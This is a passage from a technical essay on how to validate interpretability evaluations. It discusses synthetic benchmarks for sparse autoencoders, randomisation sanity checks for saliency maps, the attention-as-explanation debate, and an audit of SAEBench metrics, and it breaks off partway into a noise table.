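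The comparison somewhat favours the probes. Each probe's threshold was tuned to maximise its F1, whereas an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. The probes also used labels, so their success doesn't show that a method without labels could do as well.

### Better reconstruction with worse features

One result isolates a defect in matching pursuit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. This overlap made the other designs explain less of the variance, as expected, but matching pursuit explained more even though its MCC and F1 got worse.

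A short calculation shows how strong the overlap is. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√D, positive or negative. If k features of similar strength are active, each adds an amount of roughly that size to the reading for a feature that is off. These amounts partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of k:

interference ≈ √k × 1/√D = √(k/D)

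For SynthSAEBench this is √(34/768), or about 0.21, so a feature that is off typically produces a reading about a fifth as large as one that is on. With 256 dimensions the figure is 0.36, and with 1,536 it is 0.15.

Matching pursuit repeatedly searches for a latent that fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. When thousands of latents share a few dimensions, one of them will fit almost any remainder fairly well by chance. Selecting that latent improves the reconstruction even though it doesn't correspond to an active feature. Apart from an adjustment to the length of training, only the amount of overlap changed, and the two kinds of score moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence of a genuine method failure, at least where overlap is substantial.

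### Is the dictionary too narrow?

The features in SynthSAEBench are directions by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that the failures come from the SAEs and how they are trained. The result shows that today's SAEs can fail even when the features are linear. A language model could also have non-linear features, which would be another source of failure.

A more serious objection is that 4,096 latents can't represent 16,384 features. Neither score counts missing features, but training rewards a narrow SAE for hedging, which distorts the latents it does learn. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always narrower than the number of true features, so they want people to find ways to learn clean features anyway. That goal is reasonable, but their ablations varied overlap, correlation, firing rates, strengths and hierarchy, not the width of the SAE, so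 they don't show how much of the shortfall comes from width.

Chanin provided better evidence in a March 2026 post, *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*. He had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on improving SAE performance on the benchmark, with occasional hints. It raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84, still with 4,096 latents. With one of the changes, the SAE reconstructs the activation from its first estimate of which latents are active, then uses the remaining error to correct that estimate once. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from another refinement, which switches off latents that contribute little to the reconstruction.

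The width can therefore explain part of the shortfall in MCC, but not an F1 of 0.88. Chanin also trained 4,096 directions to reconstruct the activations from the features' true firings, so the SAE no longer had to work out which features were active. Even this oracle control reached an MCC of only about 0.87. A perfect MCC is possible at this width, since *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gets one by using the first 4,096 true directions as an SAE. The gap between 0.87 and 1 thus comes from training a narrow dictionary to reconstruct, and the gap between 0.78 and 0.87 comes from the SAE not using that width as well as it could.

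Improving detection and improving directions are partly separate problems. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which researchers kept an SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a good sparse code. Replacing the encoder did not close the gap in feature recovery. Claude's version instead trained the directions and the improved encoder together.

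### Settings that nobody can look up

Success on SynthSAEBench may not carry over to language models. The correction step seems to break on language models when it uses the setting that worked best on the benchmark, and with gentler settings Chanin could not tell improvement from noise. He suspects that Claude partly optimised for one synthetic model, and he planned to build a range of others with different properties.

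Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, or how correlated, hierarchical and overlapping they are. They defend their choices by noting that the benchmark reproduces patterns seen in SAEs trained on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs produce good features but reconstruct poorly, matching pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and supervised probes beat SAEs.

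This is some evidence of realism, but Chanin's post explains that they designed the synthetic model to be difficult, using challenges already known to trouble SAEs, so it is less surprising that SAEs have trouble with it. The agreement about which SAE designs do well is more persuasive, because nobody built it into the model directly.

The ranking also held in most of the ablations, including one with a much deeper hierarchy. But when each feature's strength varied a lot from sample to sample, the standard design had the best MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. Anyone using the benchmark to choose a design for a language model would need to know how much feature strengths vary in that model.

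We can at least compare SynthSAEBench's level of interference, 0.21, with an estimate for a real language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, with between 80 and 320 latents active. If those were the true numbers of active features, interference would be between 0.19 and 0.37, and SynthSAEBench would be towards the lower end of that range. But the researchers chose the number of active latents themselves, so the true number of active features may be different.

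### Three thousand features in a hundred dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues also built a synthetic test, with simpler data but much more overlap. Each activation is a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, in 100 dimensions. The features are independent, so there is no hierarchy to cause absorption and no correlation to exploit. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data. A feature counts as recovered if at least one latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

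In one version, every feature fires at the same rate, 0.00625. In the other, the rates range from about 0.000003 to about 0.06, with equal numbers of features in each tenfold range. TopK, the fourth design here, keeps the 20 strongest latents in every sample, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 over a batch.

| Design | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, varying rates |
|---|---|---|
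| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

With equal rates, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 features out of 3,200, and Matryoshka recovered one. TopK recovered nearly all of them.

The February 2026 version of the paper put the TopK result in an appendix. Its abstract reported that "SAEs" recover only 9 per cent of true features while explaining 71 per cent of the variance, and concluded that they "fail at their core task". The abstract of the November version, which was already on the ICML website in August, reports the failure for three of four designs, which recover 7 to 9 per cent of true features. It concludes only that strong reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found meaningful features.

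The revision is a clear improvement, because the original conclusion was about SAEs in general and one of the four SAEs tested contradicted it. Even "strong reconstruction" is a generous description. These activations are exact sums of features with no added noise, so a perfect decomposition would explain all of the variance, but the three failing designs left almost 30 per cent unexplained.

### What another method's success proves

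When one method passes a test that others fail, the failures can't be blamed on an impossible task. TopK scored 99.9 per cent without labels and with no more latents than the other three methods. This shows that the activations contain enough information to recover the directions, that an SAE of this size can represent them, and that the metric gives a high score to a good answer.

Korznikov and colleagues instead suggest that TopK's success is an artifact of the simplified setting, because on language models a trained TopK SAE scores about as well as one with randomly fixed parts. Success on simplified data may indeed not carry over to language models. But the language-model result could also mean that the scores used there fail to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Either way, TopK still recovered about 3,199 known directions in the simplified data.

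The low scores also don't show that the three failing designs can't do the task. BatchTopK differs from TopK only in how it distributes the active latents among samples, so it is surprising that recovery falls from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's simpler rule may make training more stable. If so, the other designs might succeed with a different learning rate or starting point, and their low scores would reflect the training runs more than the designs.

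One could test this by initializing a BatchTopK SAE with the directions that TopK learned. If it kept them and had a lower loss than the original BatchTopK run, the original run had got stuck. If it moved away from them and its loss fell further, the wrong features would give a lower loss under the BatchTopK design, which would be a genuine method failure.

### What overlap and rarity can excuse

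The two testbeds are difficult for different reasons:

| | SynthSAEBench | Equal rates | Varying rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 | 100 |
| Average active features | 34 | 20 | 20 |
| Interference, √(k/D) | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| SAE latents | 4,096 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Rarest feature fires once in | 2,000 samples | 160 samples | 316,000 samples |

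At an interference of 0.45, an inactive feature often looks active. Suppose an encoder had all 3,200 true directions and picked the 20 features with the highest readings. If all active features have equal strength and the interference is normally distributed, only about 7 of the 20 would be correct. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench, with independent features, gives about 30 correct out of 34.

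Heavy overlap could therefore explain an SAE's firing errors in the smaller test, but it can't explain wrong directions, because TopK found the right ones under the same interference. Presumably TopK's mistakes in individual samples averaged out over training. In SynthSAEBench, overlap is a poor explanation even for firing errors, since the supervised probes performed well despite it.

Rarity matters only when firing rates vary. If the rates were equal, every feature would appear about 62,500 times in 10 million samples, so no design could have missed a feature for lack of examples. With varying rates, the rarest feature would appear only about 32 times in 10 million samples and about 630 times in 200 million. By comparison, the rarest features in SynthSAEBench fire about 100,000 times over its 200 million training samples.

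The percentage of features recovered also gives these rare features as much weight as common ones. If the 43 per cent that TopK recovered were the most common features, they would include every feature that fires more than about once in 1,100 samples and account for nearly 99 per cent of all feature activity. On the same assumption, BatchTopK's 9 per cent would account for about 60 per cent. Whether TopK did badly depends on what the method is claimed to do. It would have captured almost all the feature activity in the data, but the 57 per cent of features it missed would matter to someone who wants an SAE to find unusual ones.

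The autoencoders plausibly missed those features because they saw too few examples of them, which could be tested by training for longer. But this doesn't explain why TopK recovered about 1,080 more features than BatchTopK from the same kind of data, since those extra features were common enough to learn.

### The same benchmark with the opposite ranking

Korznikov and colleagues later ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench too. They scored each by the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents, with either 20 or 100 latents active.

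| Design | Score with 20 active | Score with 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

They take this to confirm their earlier findings, and TopK does come out ahead again. But Matryoshka is last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it the best of the designs they tried, ahead of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The testbed is the same, so its structure can't explain the reversal.

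The most likely reason is how each group trained its SAEs. Neither 20 nor 100 is close to the true average of 34 active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that many latents in their Matryoshka SAEs rarely fired when the target was low, so they added a term to the loss to revive them. Korznikov and colleagues split the latents into groups of different relative sizes. The scores also differ, since MCC requires every latent to match a different feature and the average in the table does not. Scoring each group's trained SAEs with the other group's measure could show whether the ranking depends on the training or the score.

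## Checking that the test can separate a working method from a broken one: saliency maps and attention

TopK's success on the simplified synthetic data showed that an SAE could pass that test. Many tests lack such evidence, so a tester has to ask whether a perfect method would pass and whether a useless one would fail. Researchers have debated both questions since 2018 in work on saliency maps, which are heat maps for image classifiers.

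### Plain and guided backpropagation

The simplest saliency map is a gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for a class on image x, the map gives each pixel i the value ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. Backpropagation computes this by passing a signal from the score back through the layers. At each ReLU, the signal gets through only if the neuron was active.

*Guided backpropagation* is plain backpropagation with one added rule, which replaces any negative signal at a ReLU with zero. Suppose a pixel feeds two active neurons with a weight of 1 each, and the class score depends on those neurons with weights 2 and −3. Plain backpropagation gives the pixel 2 − 3 = −1, so brightening it lowers the score. Guided backpropagation gives it 2 + 0 = 2. The method discards evidence against the class, and its maps look much cleaner.

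### The randomisation tests

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that don't require a known correct map. In the first, the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the new map with the original at each step. A network with random weights can no longer classify, so if the map stays the same, it apparently wasn't explaining the classification. In the second, the tester trains another network on shuffled labels and compares the maps of the two networks.

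Plain gradients passed the first test, but guided backpropagation failed it, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a coarser one. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same as the map from a network with completely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using any model. They concluded that a method that fails the test is inadequate for debugging a model or explaining what it has learned.

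They described the tests as a step towards better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods, but many readers took them as one. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation metrics, still lists the first test as a way to measure whether an explanation is faithful to its model.

### When the correct map would not change either

The test assumes that a correct map must change when the network does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this depends on the task. Each image in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, contains a single centred digit. A trained network relies on the digit, so a correct map highlights it. A random network also responds to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method works. ImageNet photographs often show a single centred object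 too, so they may cause the same problem.

Yona and Greenfeld express this as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice between a trained and a random model M, and the resulting map S. The map depends on the image and the model. The task affects the model, because the network trains on it, and it affects the image, because the test images come from it. This makes the task a possible *confounder*, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. The standard remedy is to measure the effect separately for each task and take a weighted average:

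Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test includes only natural tasks in this sum.

The task changes the size of the effect, so swapping in a random network may change the map a lot for one task and hardly at all for another. The task is not strictly a confounder, because the tester compares the two networks on the same image, which blocks the path from the task through the image to the map. Still, a result from one kind of task may not hold for others.

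### Three tasks on which both methods pass

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which a trained and a random network should produce different maps:

- **Half-deleted digits.** They deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to recognise which ones were incomplete.
- **Added shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to identify the addition and another had to identify the digit, and both reached an accuracy of 0.99.
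- **Paired photographs.** They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one from a fixed group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 0.77, where guessing would give 0.2.

On all three tasks, both plain and guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. With the added shapes, the trained networks' maps highlighted whichever object the network had to identify. With the paired photographs, they highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation's earlier failure may have been an artifact of the tasks.

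Yona and Greenfeld judged the differences by looking at example maps, which is weak evidence for comparing methods. The adjusted criterion is also very lenient. The half-deletion experiment assumes that the ordinary and modified tasks are equally likely, so an intact digit gives the ordinary task a weight of 2/3 and the modified one 1/3. Even if guided backpropagation's map doesn't change on the ordinary task, a change on the modified one makes the weighted sum non-zero. They acknowledge that the corrected test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, and say that it gives no reason to prefer plain backpropagation over guided.

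The redesigned tasks also can't show whether guided backpropagation uses the later layers, which combine features into a decision. The random network differs from the trained one in every layer, including the early ones that detect edges and simple shapes. A method that ignored the later layers could still pass, because a network trained to look for rectangles probably has different early layers from one trained to read digits.

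### Evidence that keeps the network fixed

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined those layers for guided backpropagation and other methods that change the rules of backpropagation, mainly on the ImageNet networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They also found that part of the original failure came from a bug in the 2018 code, which had kept the guided maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers. But in their own version, guided backpropagation's map still didn't change when they randomised VGG-16's last layer.

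Two of their experiments don't involve a random network. In one, they used each method to explain the score for the correct class and then the score for a random class, on the same image and network. Most of the modified methods produced almost identical maps for the two classes, with a similarity very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Both classes' scores may really depend on the only object in the picture, which could explain some similarity but hardly maps that are nearly identical.

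The second experiment answers this objection better. Sixt and colleagues replaced the signal at the final layer with random numbers and passed it back through the trained network, then did the same with different random numbers. If a method uses information from the final layer, the two signals should stay different on their way to the input. The signals converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation and every other modified method except DeepLIFT and a variant equivalent to gradient times input.

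For several of these methods, this happens because they pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose every layer's matrix has the columns (2, 1) and (1, 2). A signal that starts at the first class, (1, 0), is perpendicular to one that starts at the second, (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two, and 0.997 after three, so the map comes out nearly the same whichever class one asks about.

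Guided backpropagation isn't a simple chain of matrices, so this proof doesn't cover it. But Sixt and colleagues' results agree with a separate theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues (2018), which indicates that the method tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision. Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because MNIST and ImageNet images show only one class of object each, so a map can highlight the right object even if it doesn't depend on which class is being explained.

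### Noise can pass and a correct map can fail

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found problems with the test in both directions. Researchers often measure the similarity of two maps A and B with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares them patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which is the best possible result on the test. A method that outputs random pixels would therefore pass with top marks. The 2018 study's own calibration supports this point. It found an average SSIM of about 0.0003 between real gradient maps and random noise. This confirmed that unrelated maps score near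 zero, but it also meant that noise would look extremely sensitive to the model.

Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their advantage over guided backpropagation may come from noise.

A correct map can also look insensitive, because randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour in place. Many networks have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

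Even without skip connections, regions with strong activations below the randomised layers tend to dominate the output. If one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3 per cent chance that random weights make the weaker group contribute more to the next neuron.

They also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, reversing the order from the randomisation test. This supports the view that guided maps highlight regions that matter, but it doesn't show that they explain the choice of class. In a photograph of a single dog, a map that marks the dog for every class would also do well. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how well a map that ignores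 the class can score.

### Integrated gradients on images and text

Later papers also count integrated gradients among the methods that failed on images. The method multiplies its averaged gradient at each pixel by that pixel's difference from a baseline image, which is often black. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested it with and without this multiplication. With the multiplication, the maps still showed the image's outlines after the network was randomised. Removing it almost halved the SSIM, and the maps soon looked random.

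The multiplication makes the image show up in the map. If the baseline is black, a black background pixel gets zero whatever the network's weights are. This isn't obviously a mistake, because the method is meant to divide the difference between the network's outputs on the image and on the baseline among the pixels, and a pixel that is the same in both can't have caused any of that difference.

The failure disappeared on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the same test on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The median similarity between the scores before and after randomisation was near zero, with or without the multiplication. They think this is because each word has hundreds of input numbers, and adding up their positive and negative scores removes the imprint. Their samples were small, but the choice of similarity measure had a large effect even on images,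 where the rank correlation between the maps fell almost to zero as soon as they randomised the last layer.

Binder and colleagues cite another earlier finding, that integrated gradients passes the test on images if the tester keeps the signs of the scores. The 2018 study compared absolute values. Because the result depends on whether the signs are kept, on the measure and on the type of input, the failure is weak evidence that integrated gradients ignores the model.

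### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried two fixes to the test. One was to reduce noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing maps. Gradient methods then looked worse and guided backpropagation hardly changed, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap.

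The other version drops similarity altogether. It sorts the values in a map into bins, calculates the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after randomising the entire network:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

The idea is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. But a histogram doesn't record where the bright pixels are. If all the brightness in a map moved from a dog to a cat, the score would be zero, even though the method had clearly responded to the change in the network.

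Hedström and colleagues included random maps as a negative control. These maps usually ranked lower on the entropy version than on the original test, which is an improvement, but in some settings real methods ranked below the random maps. The researchers also scored each version of the test for reliability under small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across 16 settings, the original averaged about 0.61, the smoothed version 0.62 and the entropy version 0.65. One of the repaired versions came first in every setting, but no version scored close to 1, and no saliency method did best on every task.

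Recent papers still get conflicting results from different measures. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity with the original was 0.963 after full randomisation, which would look like a bad failure on its own, but the two maps' most important tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps with no negative values. For example, a map that alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 and one that alternates between 1.2 and 0.8 rank the patches in opposite order but have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

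*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) sensibly uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. One method it examines, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomised. A correlation that high needs an explanation, even if small differences between methods mean little.

### What remains of the 2018 verdict

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, calls passing the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient for a good method. But passing isn't always necessary, because a good method can fail when randomisation would hardly change the correct map. Binder and colleagues would keep the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, passes when the test is used this way.

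The general ranking of plain gradients above guided backpropagation therefore does not hold up, but guided backpropagation does largely ignore the layers that decide between classes. Sixt and colleagues found this while holding the network fixed, on the kind of network people use the method on, and a separate theory predicts it. It is a genuine method failure when someone claims that the map explains why the network chose one class over another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) still treats the insensitivity of such methods as a fact that theories need to explain.

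A weaker claim is that guided backpropagation shows which parts of an image the network's learned features respond to. Yona and Greenfeld's maps support this claim, which may be enough for some uses. One could test how much this claim explains by training a single network to classify both the digit and the added shape, with separate outputs on top of shared layers. If the guided maps for the two outputs were the same, the method's success on the original test probably came from early layers that had learned not to respond to the irrelevant object.

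### Attention on tasks that do not need it

A similar dispute concerns attention in text classifiers. These classifiers read a text with a recurrent network, which processes words in order and produces a list of numbers hᵢ at each position. An attention layer gives each position a weight αᵢ, with the weights adding up to one, and the classifier predicts from the weighted sum Σαᵢhᵢ. People often took a high weight to mean that the word at that position was important to the prediction.

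Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often had little correlation with gradient-based measures of importance. They also shuffled the attention weights in trained classifiers, and searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often got nearly the same predictions. They argued that if very different attention weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the explanation for it.

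Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They trained the same classifiers with every weight fixed at the same value, so that attention could not pick out any word. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect:

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 0.938 | 0.899 |
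| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last two datasets, learning where to attend barely helps, so it is unsurprising that shuffled weights give the same predictions. This result is not evidence about attention on tasks where it matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

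This control shows that a classifier can do without attention, but a classifier trained with attention might still depend on it. A more direct check would be to set the trained classifier's attention weights to uniform, without retraining, and see whether its predictions change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without requiring that a single model could produce them all. An average IMDb review in the dataset has 179 words, so many different weightings of the same hᵢ give the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This restricted the alternatives, but they still found models with clearly different attention that classified about as well as the originals.

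They then used the weights from each model to guide a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights, although the alternative model itself had scored 0.905. They take this as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter.

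The experiment suggests that the original weights pick out words that help predict the label. But a recurrent network can carry information from one word to the position of another, so the alternative weights might correctly show where the second model gets its information and still be useless to a classifier that processes each word separately. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the data than about whether attention is faithful to the model.

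Part of Jain and Wallace's conclusion still holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations between attention and other importance measures convincing, and they agree that alternative attention distributions exist for some tasks. These findings are evidence against treating attention as the only true explanation of a prediction, but they don't show that it can't give a plausible one. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, described the debate as "unlikely to be resolved soon". *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends using saliency methods instead for finding the most important input words, though the choice of saliency method then needs its own checks.

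*SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) applied the uniform-attention control to networks that classify brain recordings. Making the weights uniform changed average performance by at most 0.36 points in six comparisons. In these networks, the largest weight in a row can be at most e (about 2.7) times the smallest, so the control alone can't distinguish a task that doesn't benefit from attention from attention that is too close to uniform to help. The paper therefore also tested sharper attention, which didn't consistently outperform uniform weights either.

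## Checking that the metric measures the claimed property

A method can find the right structure on a sound testbed and still score badly if the metric doesn't measure the property claimed for the method. The same mismatch can give a useless method a good score. Both have happened with SAEs, partly because people call an SAE "good" for several different properties, and an SAE can have one without the others.

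### Four ways to be right about a feature

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions. The direction (1, 0) represents "dog" and (0, 1) represents "red", each with strength 1 when active, and one input in ten contains a dog. The rest of the model uses only the first dimension, so "red" has no effect on the output. A perfect SAE has one latent for each feature. Each latent has the same direction as its feature and fires exactly when that feature is active, and the SAE reconstructs every activation without error.

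An SAE can also reconstruct everything exactly with the wrong directions. Suppose it instead has three latents, pointing along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A dog that isn't red activates the first two, which add up to (1, 0). A red object that isn't a dog activates the first and third, and a red dog activates only the first. No latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either feature, and the first activates whenever either feature is present.

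Suppose we swap the directions of the perfect SAE's two latents. The latent that fires on dogs now adds "red" to the reconstruction, but anyone who looks only at its firing will still see a perfect dog detector. MCC, SynthSAEBench's direction score, stays at 1 because it compares the learned directions with the true ones and ignores when each latent fires. F1 drops sharply because it treats each latent as a detector of the feature closest to its direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sensibly report directions, firing and reconstruction as separate scores.

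An SAE can learn the right directions and still have latents that fire on the wrong inputs. If both latents of the perfect SAE are always at least slightly active, the "dog" latent fires on every input. Its recall is 1, but only one in ten of its firings is correct, so its F1 is 0.18.

Whether a latent affects the model's output is a separate property from whether it matches a feature. The perfect SAE's "red" latent has the right direction and activates at the right times, but deleting it never changes the output. Deleting the latent that points along (1, 1) does change the output, even though that latent matches neither feature.

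### How to test a metric

A tester can start with an oracle control. If the known correct answer does badly, a low score can't count against a method.

Random answers are useful negative controls, but near misses reveal more. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. Recall, the share of the neuron's active images that fit the explanation, is perfect for "animal", which is too broad. Precision, the share of images fitting the explanation that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", which is too narrow. Comparing against random explanations would probably not reveal either metric's fault.

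Repeating the measurement with new random seeds shows how large a difference must be to exceed the variation between seeds. On a testbed where true quality is known, the tester can also score many solutions of varying quality and check whether the metric ranks them correctly. This check is useful because a metric could pass all the others and still rank ordinary, imperfect solutions badly.

### The SAEBench audit

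SAEBench is the standard set of scores for SAEs trained on language models. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, the scores are stand-ins for the quality people care about. David Chanin, who helped to build SAEBench, audited its general quality scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*:

- *Sparse probing* picks the k latents that best indicate a concept, such as "this text is in French", trains a classifier on them and reports its accuracy. A newer version, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5.
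- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The tester deletes the N latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) deletes the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the average damage to the classifiers for other professions.
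- *Automated interpretability* uses one language model to describe a latent from texts that activate it, and another to predict from the description which other texts will.
- *RAVEL* measures whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, and leave other facts alone.

To compare the scores with true quality, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on SynthSAEBench's synthetic activations. They covered five designs, each trained with seven targets for the number of active latents. An oracle SAE used the first 4,096 true directions and their exact activations, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. Three other SAEs served as degraded controls, two with random weights and one with its directions shuffled among the latents.

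Chanin then rebuilt sparse probing, SCR and TPP with synthetic features in place of languages and professions. He couldn't do the same for automated interpretability, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model. As a further negative control, some tasks used features beyond the first 4,096, which the SAEs had presumably not learned. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and MCC over the 35 trained SAEs, with k = 1, 4 and 16 for probing and N = 10, 100 and 500 for SCR and TPP.

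| Score | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single learned features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of learned features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP, learned features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features not learned | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With N = 500, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores. This may be because a good SAE keeps the unwanted feature in very few latents, so most of the 500 deletions remove something else.

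At its standard setting of N = 10, SCR has a correlation of 0.65, but the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR can therefore rank imperfect SAEs fairly well and still give a perfect one a lower score than some of them. Continuing to improve an SAE's SCR score might eventually make it less like the perfect one.

Part of the oracle's poor result, however, may come from its narrow dictionary, which leaves out 12,288 features, including some children of features it includes. A child is active only when its parent is, so a classifier can still detect the parent through a missing child after the parent's latent is deleted. If a trained SAE had blended parent and child into one latent, deleting that latent would remove both. SCR would still score an SAE higher for blending features, which is a fault in a metric meant to measure how well an SAE separates them.

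At its standard setting, TPP has almost no correlation with MCC and a correlation of −0.69 with F1. Chanin counts a score as valid if it tracks either measure, so TPP is not valid at this setting. Its correlation with MCC improves with larger N, but that correlation is even higher for features the SAEs had not learned, so TPP is probably measuring something other than how well the SAEs learned the other features.

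Sparse probing does much better, but it saturates. With k = 16, nearly every trained SAE classified single learned features with over 99 per cent accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the score cannot help in choosing between SAEs in that range. Its correlation with F1 on the same tasks is also poor, at −0.22. The classifier sets its own threshold for each latent, so the score does not penalise a latent for firing too often as long as it fires more strongly when the feature is present.

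### How much the scores vary by chance

To measure noise, Chanin ran each benchmark five times on one published SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two single runs has standard deviation √2 × s. With s estimated from only five runs, the smallest difference that is reliable at the usual 95 per cent level is

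2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
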